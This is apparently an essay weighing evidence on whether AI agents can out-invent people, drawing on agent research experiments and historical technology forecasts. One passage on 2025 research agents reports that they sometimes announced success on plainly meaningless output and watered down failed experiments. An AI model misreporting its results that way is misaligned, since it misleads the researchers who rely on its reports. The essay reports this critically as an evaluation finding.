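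Bad reviews didn't make the agents change course either. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds none recommended acceptance. Many of the objections matched those human graders raised later. The agents added caveats to their claims when they needed to start again with a better experiment. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget probably wouldn't have saved the papers.

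The graders found a few results interesting, including the persona agent's report that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more generally.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. They had also solved the problem in their own way, and the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey clearly preferred ideas like their own. No person worked under the agents' limits of six days and $3,000, and the original authors had months. The agents fell well short of a conference standard, but a researcher with the same time and budget might have too.

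Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. In October, *Into the Unknown* (2026) extended the test to nine agents, some of them newer, and to open problems from 15 papers. A language model checked each of the 135 submissions against a long list of requirements, and none met them all. With the threshold lowered to 90 per cent of the requirements, GPT-6 Astra passed on four of the 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each, Claude Fable 5 on two, and the other five agents on none. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how often human papers meet such a strict standard, and the model's grading may contain mistakes.

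Agents have improved, though. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research with models from 2025, though people still helped select the ideas. Three of the four failed during coding or evaluation. When an experiment went wrong, the agents tended to simplify it until little of the original idea was left, and they sometimes announced success when the output was plainly meaningless. A year later, the agents in the shadow evaluations handled the code and gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. The projects were different, so this is a loose comparison, but the main difficulty seems to have moved from running experiments to choosing them.

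### A society of agents

In a much larger experiment, whose organisers reported their results in November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks posting their research on alphaXiv, a website where scientists discuss preprints. The laboratories chose the models, the general subjects and the budgets. The agents formed hypotheses, ran computations and criticised one another's work. They produced 936 manuscripts, and one laboratory started a journal with agents as its authors, editors and reviewers.

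Two AI judges then compared 202 of these papers with similar human preprints, without being told which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian press account, gives the average marks out of ten:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
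| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead in rigour is about five times as large as their deficit in novelty. The novelty gap looks much wider on another measure. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of the agents' papers introduced a new concept, compared with 89 per cent of the human ones. Both measures can be right, because a careful variation on a known test may deserve a decent mark for novelty without containing a new concept. People may also just be quicker to coin names for their work, which would inflate their count.

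The choice of judges is the main weakness. Bao and colleagues had three language models rate ideas on the same scale their scientists used, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The usual automatic methods did about as well as chance at picking the more novel of two ideas. Finished papers may be easier to judge than bare ideas, but people need to confirm the novelty marks in the table.

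The marks for rigour are doubtful too, because a paper can look rigorous to a judge who only reads it and still be wrong. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that rerunning the code to check important criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. A reviewer had already raised a serious objection in each of these cases, so the rate across all 936 papers may be much lower. Human preprints might also do badly if somebody reran their code.

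All the research was computational, and the report had not been peer reviewed. The laboratories also described their own involvement, and nobody fully verified their accounts. If some laboratories steered their agents without disclosing it, the papers overstate what the machines did alone.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran a smaller experiment at Purdue University. They gave groups of agents a subject, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and much of the work looked like the small advances that fill most scientists' careers. But they have not yet reviewed most of the output, and they did not give any people the same task.

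Checking a machine's work can take a lot of time even when the work is right. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46 per cent of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that saved time checking its output.

### Figures from the companies

AI companies also measure how much of their own research they have handed over to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

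Even if the ratings are accurate, they only show how Anthropic divides work between its staff and Claude. A company may give a task to a machine because the machine does it better, because it is cheaper, or because its researchers would rather do something else. The rise over six months is evidence that Anthropic's staff find Claude increasingly useful, since they have little reason to delegate work to a system that wastes their time, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude does the work better than they would.

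Outsiders can rarely check such claims. In July, for example, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with part of a smaller model's training and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI did not mention this contribution in the 81-page document it published about its new models.

### When every copy has the same idea

A program's great advantage is that its owner can run thousands of copies, but how much the copies help depends on how different their ideas are. If each idea has a one-in-ten chance of working and ten inventors propose ten unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. If all ten propose the same idea, the chance is still 10 per cent.

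Discarding duplicate ideas before testing costs little, so they needn't add much to the cost of each invention. But a search that keeps producing the same ideas misses others, and running more copies of the model doesn't fix that.

Language models seem to produce similar proposals. Bao and colleagues measured how similar the proposals for each paper were, and those from ordinary chat models were more alike than those from any other group. Proposals from the same company's models were no more alike than proposals from rival companies' models, so using several suppliers adds little variety. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, produced a wider range. It remains unclear whether that range was as wide as people's, because the comparison gave no robust result.

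People's ideas also become more alike when they use a model for help. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, cite a brainstorming experiment in which 94 per cent of the toy designs people made with AI overlapped in concept, while none of those made without it did. Other studies they cite found that writing with a language model made individual pieces better but more alike. Users who see only their own work may not realise how closely it resembles other people's.

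Lai and colleagues also followed 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. Over several weeks, each agent's posts became less varied, and the agents became slightly more like one another. Social network posts are very different from inventions, but these agents read and answered each other much as agents in a research swarm do, and that interaction did not keep their posts varied.

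Science as a whole shows some signs of narrowing. Bao and colleagues examined nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science published between 2010 and 2025. The share that reported no null result had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and more steeply in medicine, where scientists use AI more. The timing suggests AI may have contributed, but much else changed in science after 2022, including the end of the rush of pandemic research.

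They also simulated a field in which AI raises the number of studies but makes them share errors. Unlike random errors, shared errors don't cancel out as studies accumulate. In the simulation, a mixture of people and AI did better than AI alone. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the simulation assumed that AI adds shared errors. If newer models make fewer of them, the best mixture would contain fewer people.

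### What a sentence from a person can change

Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, built a system that lets an agent choose its own research question. Over 13 development runs, he rewrote the agent's instructions on where to look and recorded which questions it considered each time.

When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent tended to propose questions related to its own computing environment. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage and similar topics, apparently prompted by the limits on its own computer. Seven of the candidates in that run matched ones from the run before, although the agent couldn't see the earlier list. Fujimura then removed the field from the instructions and added a suggestion to look for problems in society that open data could help with. Fourteen of the next 15 candidates were about such problems,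 and the agent chose to study how authorities monitor drinking water for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

These runs were not a controlled experiment, because Fujimura changed other instructions along the way and sorted the candidates himself. But the shifts were large and came from one or two sentences. If human direction can be that brief, it adds almost nothing to the cost of an invention. Knowing which sentence to write is harder, and Fujimura needed a dozen runs to find his.

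A good instruction can also be reused. Once Fujimura had settled on a procedure, he stopped changing it and reported five consecutive runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, whatever the result. Each run produced a complete paper with no further research advice from a person. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop, which is a modest standard, and Bao and colleagues' results give reason not to trust AI reviewers much. No human researchers attempted the same task.

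On Moltbook, some agents kept producing unusual posts while most became repetitive. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 people who ran agents there and surveyed 53. Owners of the more novel agents cared more about novelty. They gave their agents varied material, often drawn from their own odd interests, and changed it when the output became dull. Intervening more often made no difference by itself. The study can't show that these habits caused the novelty, since owners who give their agents strange material may differ from other owners in many other ways.

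Lai and colleagues also cite an experiment with 879 people and GPT-4o that compared different kinds of networks. AI-only networks started out creative, but their ideas became less varied over time. Networks that mixed people with AI stayed creative and ended up with the most varied ideas. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the result concerns variety, which is useful to an inventor only if some of the ideas work.

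People may therefore contribute mainly by being different from the machine and from one another, but these studies don't show that the difference has to come from a person. A chess program that imitated human players could supply a useful human style, and an agent with its own laboratory would meet surprises it couldn't get from reading. For now, though, a person with an unusual interest is an easy source of variety.

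### Which claim each result bears on

The table sorts the comparisons by the claim they bear on: step (one part of inventing), solo (a machine alone against a person alone) or team (machines against any team that includes people).

| Comparison | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Step | Machine ahead on novelty until people tried the ideas |
| Bao and colleagues | Step | Models behind people at proposing null hypotheses; no other direct comparison |
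| RE-Bench and METR's speedrun test | Solo | Machine ahead on small budgets, behind on large ones |
| Zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Solo | Machine ahead on one problem |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Solo | Machine well below a conference standard |
| *Into the Unknown* | Solo | No submission met every requirement |
| The alphaXiv experiment | Solo | Machine ahead on rigour, behind on novelty, with AI judges |
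| Anthropic's 26 per cent | Team | Work shared with people; no comparison |
| Networks of people and GPT-4o | Team | Mixed groups more diverse than AI alone |

The step claim is safe, if only because agents now write code and run experiments faster than people can. The solo claim holds for some problems that can be scored automatically, but there is no good evidence for it where someone has to decide what would count as an answer. Several of the entries under the solo claim give the machine too much credit, since people chose the subject or the question.

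Hardly anyone has tested the team claim. A proper test would give the same unpublished question to agents, to researchers, and to researchers working with agents. The groups would have equal budgets, and the graders wouldn't know which group wrote what. Kirgis and colleagues already have most of the method, but this test would need many more questions and many more researchers willing to share unpublished ones.

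## How have forecasts of technology been wrong in both directions?

Technology forecasters have been too pessimistic, expecting an advance later than it came or calling it impossible before someone achieved it. They have also been too optimistic, expecting an advance too early or promising one that has not come. People have made both errors about the same technologies, sometimes within a few years of each other.

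| Technology | Error | Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Pessimistic | *New York Times*, October 1903 | A working flying machine might take "from one million to ten million years" | The Wright brothers flew 69 days later |
| Flight | Optimistic | *Reader's Digest*, 1966 | Flying cars and rocket packs by 1999 | Neither is in everyday use |
| Nuclear energy | Pessimistic | Albert Einstein, December 1934 | Nobody would convert matter into energy "for practical purposes" | First chain reaction in 1942, power stations in the 1950s |
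| Nuclear energy | Optimistic | Lewis Strauss, 1954 | "Our children" would have electricity "too cheap to meter" | Households still have meters |
| Space travel | Pessimistic | Lee de Forest, 1957 | A crewed voyage to the moon "will never occur" | Astronauts landed in 1969 |
| Space travel | Optimistic | 82 scientists, reported by *Time*, 1966 | A permanent moon base "long before AD 2000" | Nobody has built one |
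| Communications | Pessimistic | Robert Metcalfe, 1995 | The internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996 | It kept growing |
| Communications | Optimistic | AT&T, 1964 | Customers would want a picture telephone | It never caught on |

### What Rutherford and Einstein said

The table omits the most famous pessimistic forecast about nuclear energy because it was hardly an error. In 1932 two members of Ernest Rutherford's laboratory split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Newspapers were promising limitless power when Rutherford, who had shown that atoms have nuclei, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as replying that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal", and with present knowledge, was talking moonshine.

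He was right about those means. Each lithium atom that split released about 17 million electronvolts, the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. But only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

In Rutherford's native New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) left out the qualification and said experiments had proved the hope of releasing "the mighty energy of nature" to be moonshine. Other reports of the speech also differ. According to a biography published in 1939, Rutherford added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, a forecast that proved wrong.

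Rutherford may have played down atomic energy on purpose. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and wanted to delay it. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether he meant it seriously. In 1936 he said publicly that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could produce slow ones cheaply.

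At a news conference in Pittsburgh in December 1934, reporters asked Einstein about atomic energy. He said he felt "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure" that it would not be possible to turn matter into energy for practical purposes, and he compared the attempt to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds (Topper and Vincent, 2007, *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence*). The comparison works for protons, which the experimenter has to supply one by one. It fails for a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others.

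A different sentence usually appears under Einstein's name, saying there was "not the slightest indication" that anyone would ever obtain nuclear energy. The quotation is doubtful, at least in that form. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, dates it to 1932, while Freethink's *We are spectacularly bad at predicting the future* dates it to 1934. Neither gives a source, and the sentence is not among the remarks that Topper and Vincent quote. Communications of the ACM also reports that Thomas Watson of IBM estimated in 1943 that the world might want five computers. That remark is even more famous, but nobody has found a record of him making it.

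### Failures of nerve and of imagination

In a 1962 chapter reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided pessimistic errors into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. A failure of imagination occurs when the forecaster doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

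Clarke's example of failed nerve is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes a passage in which Newcomb considered it all but proved that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Newcomb and Rutherford both considered only what was already known, but the known means were sufficient in Newcomb's case and not in Rutherford's. Clarke points out that the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print, in the work of George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others, and light petrol engines existed.

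The *New York Times* published an even worse argument just after Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed to launch a piloted flying machine. In an editorial quoted by IFLScience, the writer called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" and supposed that evolution needed a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. By that standard, mathematicians and mechanics might need millions of years to build a flying machine. The numbers were probably a joke, but the comparison was still bad because engineers, unlike evolution, can aim for flight and start by copying a wing.

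De Forest, an American radio pioneer, is an even clearer case of failed nerve than Newcomb. As Freethink quotes him, he described a multi-stage rocket that would take people into the moon's gravitational field, where they would make observations and perhaps land before returning to earth, and he said it would never happen. NASA did roughly what he described twelve years later. Communications of the ACM quotes him more bluntly, so his exact words are uncertain, but the forecast is the same in both versions.

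People who work on a technology can also misjudge it. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. Someone who builds gliders knows more about their flaws than a journalist does, which can make the remaining problems look bigger than they are. Wright's forecast did little harm because he kept working.

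A forecaster can know exactly what a technology lacks without knowing when the missing part will arrive. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, wrote that by the late nineteenth century he had solved everything about flight except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for the power they gave. The analyst Benedict Evans uses the case in *Not even wrong* to show how abruptly such a gap can close, as this one did when the internal combustion engine arrived.

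The physicist Lev Landau made the best forecast of this kind about nuclear energy. In 1934 somebody asked him whether it was science fiction. He replied that it seemed to be with charged particles such as protons, but that if anyone found a reaction that was set off by neutrons and released more neutrons, "one is all set". Neutrons have no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. Landau gave no date and did not say that such a reaction existed, but he said what to look for, which was much more useful than Einstein's near certainty.

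By his own account, Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper in 1933, and as he crossed a street he thought of an element that would absorb one neutron and emit two. He began his search with beryllium, which was the wrong element. According to Badash and colleagues, he seems to have been the only person who thought seriously about a chain reaction in those years, and he kept the idea secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied what he lacked in December 1938, when they discovered that neutrons could split uranium.

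Cases like these led Clarke to a law, which Worlds Without End gives in a shortened form: when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong". This is a bad rule for forecasting, because distinguished scientists of all ages correctly say that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. It is more useful to ask whether the invention would break a law of nature, as a perpetual-motion machine would, or only lacks a better part, as Maxim's machine lacked a better engine.

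### Possible, but at what price?

Strauss was chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he promised electricity too cheap to meter, in a speech to science writers. His defenders later said he meant fusion, which the commission was then working on in secret. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. When reporters asked Strauss days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he repeated the promise and said he hoped to live to see it, though he died in 1974.

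The reactors came quickly, but Strauss was wrong about the bill, as electricity companies said at the time. One company's president called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of what customers paid. If fuel accounts for $20 of a $100 bill, and the rest pays for power stations, cables and staff, free fuel cuts the bill only to $80. If the new power station costs more to build than the old one, the bill may not fall at all. In *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, Terzic (2018) described the promise as still unfulfilled after 64 years.

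The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* quotes the vacuum-cleaner manufacturer Alex Lewyt as saying in 1955 that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would "probably be a reality in 10 years", but gives no source. If Lewyt did say it, he overlooked the fact that a house with electricity already has cheap power for cleaning a carpet. A reactor would have to be safer, lighter and cheaper than a plug.

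Lewyt also sold vacuum cleaners. Freethink advises asking who would benefit if a prediction came true, which is sensible as long as we ask it about everybody. The electricity companies that mocked Strauss were right, even though they made their money from metered electricity and so had as much of an interest as Lewyt did.

The scientists who expected a moon base had taken part in a study by RAND, an American research institute. According to Freethink, *Time* reported that 82 of them agreed on the base and also expected people to have landed on Mars. In 1966 this must have looked like a modest extension of NASA's work, but the last Apollo crew left the moon in 1972, and no government has paid for a base since. Rocket scientists can judge whether a rocket could supply a base, but even when 82 of them agree, they have no special knowledge of what taxpayers will be willing to fund for thirty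 years.

AT&T made its forecast by building a product, the picture telephone. It introduced the device at the 1964 World's Fair, and Communications of the ACM lists it among the inventions that never caught on. The first customer for a picture telephone has nobody to call. Ten customers make 45 possible pairs, but a pair is useful only if the two people know each other. AT&T was right that people would like to see each other, but wrong that they would buy a special machine to do it. Video calls became common decades later, on computers and mobile phones that people had bought for other reasons.

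The rocket packs that *Reader's Digest* forecast in 1966 had a more basic problem than price, because nobody could carry enough fuel on their back for a long flight. The wording of this forecast is uncertain, since it too comes from the World Economic Forum's list. Evans describes a rocket pack that already existed, the Bell Rocket Belt, which flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel a second. Half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes of fuel. Evans points out that people knew this in 1962, so anyone who did the arithmetic could have ruled out the forecast before it appeared.

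### What is it for?

Even after an invention works, people may not see what it is good for. The Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg studied why, and the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* summarises his reasons. New technologies are usually primitive at first, and their success may depend on other inventions that don't exist yet. In his examples, leading scientists and businesspeople failed to foresee the later uses of inventions such as the telephone, the transistor and the computer.

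Rosenberg's best example is the laser. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, were reportedly reluctant at first to apply for a patent on it, because they thought it had nothing to do with telephones. The laser had little use for telephones until engineers learned to send its light through thin glass fibres. In 1966 the best telephone cable across the Atlantic could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic cable, in 1988, could carry 40,000. To see the laser's value to their employer, the lawyers would have had to foresee a second invention as well.

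*Popular Mechanics* made a similar mistake in 1949, when it suggested that future computers might weigh "only 1.5 tons". People now laugh at this, but the forecast was hopeful at the time, because the computer it was based on weighed 30 tons. The forecast assumed a smaller version of the same machine, still full of vacuum tubes, and engineers soon beat it. It is hard to say whether the forecast was too pessimistic or was correct but didn't look far enough ahead.

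Optimists can also pick the wrong use. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium, which glows by itself, would soon light bicycle lamps. Instead, it was used to light watch dials and treat cancer. Bolton was right to notice the glow, but he could not know how scarce radium would be or how much it could harm the people who handled it.

### Does Amara's law fit?

In 1978, Roy Amara, an American researcher who was president of the Institute for the Future, combined the two errors in one law. It holds that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. On this view, people expect too much at first, lose interest when their expectations aren't met, and then miss the slow changes that follow.

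Video calling fits Amara's law, but the other seven forecasts in the table don't. All four pessimists underestimated what would happen in the short run, if we count de Forest's twelve years as short. The *New York Times* was proved wrong within ten weeks. Strauss, *Reader's Digest* and the RAND scientists expected too much over thirty years or more, whereas Amara thought people expect too little over the long run.

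This test is unfair because Amara was writing about how much a technology changes life, rather than when it arrives. He was also describing what people generally believe, and a few memorable quotations may be a poor guide to that. But his law leaves the length of the short run undefined, so whatever happens to a technology, someone can choose a dividing line afterwards that makes the law come out true. The law is a reasonable warning against giving up on an invention after a disappointing decade, but we can't use it to predict which disappointing inventions will recover.

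### When does an error come to light?

De Forest's forecast was proved wrong on 20 July 1969, when two astronauts landed on the moon. Strauss's forecast about the children of 1954 has not come true, since they still pay for electricity by the unit, but no single event has disproved it. Some of them are still alive, so it could arguably still come true.

How easily a forecast can be proved wrong depends more on its wording than on whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. Lewyt allowed ten years for his vacuum cleaner, so his forecast had failed by 1965 as plainly as de Forest's had by 1969. The moon base was due by the end of 2000 and had not been built. Metcalfe, who had co-invented the Ethernet system for connecting computers, made a pessimistic forecast with a deadline. He expected the existing internet to break before 1997, but it was still working when that year began.

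A forecast without a deadline, like the conjecture that machines will "eventually" out-invent people, is harder to prove wrong. For twelve years, the lack of a moon landing seemed to confirm de Forest's view that people would never get there.

A technology can also arrive almost unnoticed. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, but for some time many Americans refused to believe it. *They Wouldn't Believe* describes acquaintances of the brothers who avoided the subject because they were embarrassed to discuss anything so preposterous. One reason for the disbelief was that eminent scientists, including Newcomb, had explained in print why nobody could fly, so his forecast made people less likely to notice the evidence against it.

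Those first flights did not strictly refute Newcomb, because he had denied that people could fly long distances and the longest flight that day lasted less than a minute. Scientific American cited his words against him after Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, in stages, in 1911. In Einstein's case, military secrecy caused the delay. Physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, but the public did not learn that atomic energy had been harnessed until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

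The sizes of the two errors are also hard to compare. Wilbur Wright was wrong by 48 years, and that figure is fixed. The RAND scientists are already wrong by more than 26 years, and their error will grow until somebody builds a permanent moon base. If that happens in 2040, they will have been right about the base but at least 40 years wrong about the date, and if it never happens, they will have been wrong about the base too.

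### What the lists leave out

Most people know about wrong technology forecasts from lists of bad predictions, which are a poor guide to how often forecasters are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Of the 15 quotations listed in Communications of the ACM, only one is clearly too optimistic, a promise from the chairman of General Motors that society would be paperless by the end of the century. In the World Economic Forum's list, at least four of the ten predictions clearly are, including Edison's supposed claim that it would be easy to turn iron into gold. Someone who read only the magazine's list would conclude that experts are far too pessimistic, but the Forum's list makes the errors look fairly balanced. Three of the Forum's predictions also appear in the magazine, so reading more lists adds less evidence than it seems to.

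Lists of failed predictions favour famous people who were badly wrong. A mechanic who expected aeroplanes within ten years would have been right in 1903, but his forecast would not be amusing enough to include. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article, would be left out for the same reason. It expressed regret at the newspapers' scorn and pointed out that no scientist succeeds in every experiment. This was a sounder response to Langley's failure than that of the *New York Times*, but hardly anyone remembers it.

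Collections of failed forecasts can also make a forecast look worse than it was. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes a second *New York Times* editorial, published a week before the Wrights flew, which advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships. The advice may have been sound for Langley, who never got a piloted machine into the air, but the timing makes it look absurd.

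Other forecasts fail because people act on them. Communications of the ACM makes this point about the "Y2K" problem, the fear that computers would go wrong on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years repairing the software, and little went wrong. Yet the magazine includes a 1999 warning about Y2K by Leon Kappelman in its list of 15 errors, which is odd if warnings like his prompted some of the repairs.

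Badash and colleagues show the range of opinion better, because they collected scientists' statements about atomic energy over four decades, whether right or wrong. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote during the First World War that nobody knew how to release the energy "yet", and was convinced that somebody would. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in 1935. Early in 1936, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of their energy seemed. In 1924, J. B. S. Haldane wrongly expected travel to the moon to come before atomic energy. These were all able scientists, and several of them had much the same facts.

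Some forecasts came true but were too vague to be much use. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. He was right, but he would also have been right if it had first happened in 2020. Despite all the discussion of atomic energy, Badash and colleagues found nobody who had considered that a heavy atom might split in two, which is how people eventually released that energy.

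Even this fuller record is biased, because historians collect old forecasts about atomic energy because it arrived. Few people would collect forecasts about technologies that never arrived, such as nuclear vacuum cleaners. If they did, they would find plenty of sceptics who were right but whom nobody has had reason to quote.

Evans describes two "equal and opposite fallacies" that come from reading too much into such stories. One is to dismiss an invention because it looks like a useless toy. The other is to defend it by saying that people always dismiss new inventions, as they did aeroplanes. Newcomb's mistake about flight therefore doesn't weaken doubts about inventing machines, nor does Strauss's mistake about electricity bills weaken hopes for them. Evans would ask why the device should keep improving. The Wrights' first aeroplane could barely clear a few sand dunes, but nothing in its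 design prevented a better one, and within six years Louis Blériot had flown across the English Channel. The rocket belt had no such prospects, because the weight of its fuel already limited it.

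## How far can technological change be predicted at all?

Newcomb, Strauss and the others may simply have been bad forecasters. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some forecasts are impossible for anybody, however careful. He put the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against Marxists and others who thought they had found laws of history. Its main steps are these:

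1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, as far as it depends on new knowledge.

Popper's reason for the second step was that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it. Popper thought the argument held for calculating machines as well as for people. If he was right, a machine that invents could not predict its own inventions either.

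The argument rules out predicting the content of new knowledge, but many other predictions remain possible. The Stone Age man could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones without knowing what it would be. He could also have guessed how soon it would come, or how heavy a stone one person could then move. Popper himself accepted that people can sometimes predict what will happen under given conditions.

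The argument is also weaker for inventions than for discoveries, because a person can describe a machine without being able to build it, whereas writing out a complete proof produces the proof. Leonardo drew a flying machine and de Forest described a moon rocket, but neither could build what he had described. Even a partial description can help, as Landau's did for nuclear energy.

### When several people invent the same thing

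In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published evidence that inventions don't usually depend on rare flashes of genius, whose timing nobody could predict even roughly. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, for example, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

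Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that an invention combines things people already have, and that any large society contains enough able people to combine them. Once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat. If they were right, a forecaster needs to know only whether the parts of an invention exist, not who will combine them.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had examined 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber, argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. Scientists often drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, so only one name gets into the record. Merton thought that a great scientist makes many discoveries that various other people would have made later, so losing that scientist would slow science down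 more than it would change where science ends up.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that lists of inventions made independently by several people treat different things as the same. "Steamboat" is a label for many vessels with different engines and hulls, and the vaguer the label, the more inventors it has. Inventors are also less independent than they look, because they read the same journals and hear the same rumours. OpenAI, for example, began its work on the Navier–Stokes problem after a rumour about other people's progress. The lists also leave out inventions whose parts were ready but which nobody made.

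To estimate how many of those there might be, the historian Derek de Solla Price in 1963 imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. Several men reach for some of the apples, and no one reaches for others. He compared the result with Merton's count.

| People who reach the same apple, or make the same discovery | Apples, by chance | Discoveries in Merton's count |
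|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

Apart from the largest groups, the two columns are close. So multiple discoveries may be common even if no particular discovery was bound to happen when it did. In Price's orchard, 368 apples stay on the tree after the first round, although every one is ripe. If the men keep reaching at random over the same branches, about 5 per cent of the apples remain after three rounds. If a round lasted ten years, most ripe inventions would be made within a decade, but one in twenty would take more than thirty years.

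The close fit depends on Price's choice to have as many men as apples, and it doesn't prove that inventing works like this. But nuclear fission is a real example of a ripe apple that several people missed. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and other laboratories did similar experiments for four years before Hahn and Strassmann recognised what was happening. Everything needed for the discovery was available in 1934, but no forecaster could have known that.

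### What people find when they count

Lists of inventions that several people made independently include only successes, so they can't show how well people predict inventions. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts first and then checking all of them.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made in those fifty years against what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change.

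Wise also found that people predicted the effects of a technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, wrote in 1963 that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented". The essay *You can't predict the future by inventing it* replies that even inventors cannot foresee what their inventions will lead to decades later. Wise's result supports a milder version of this claim, since predictions about effects were less accurate but not always wrong.

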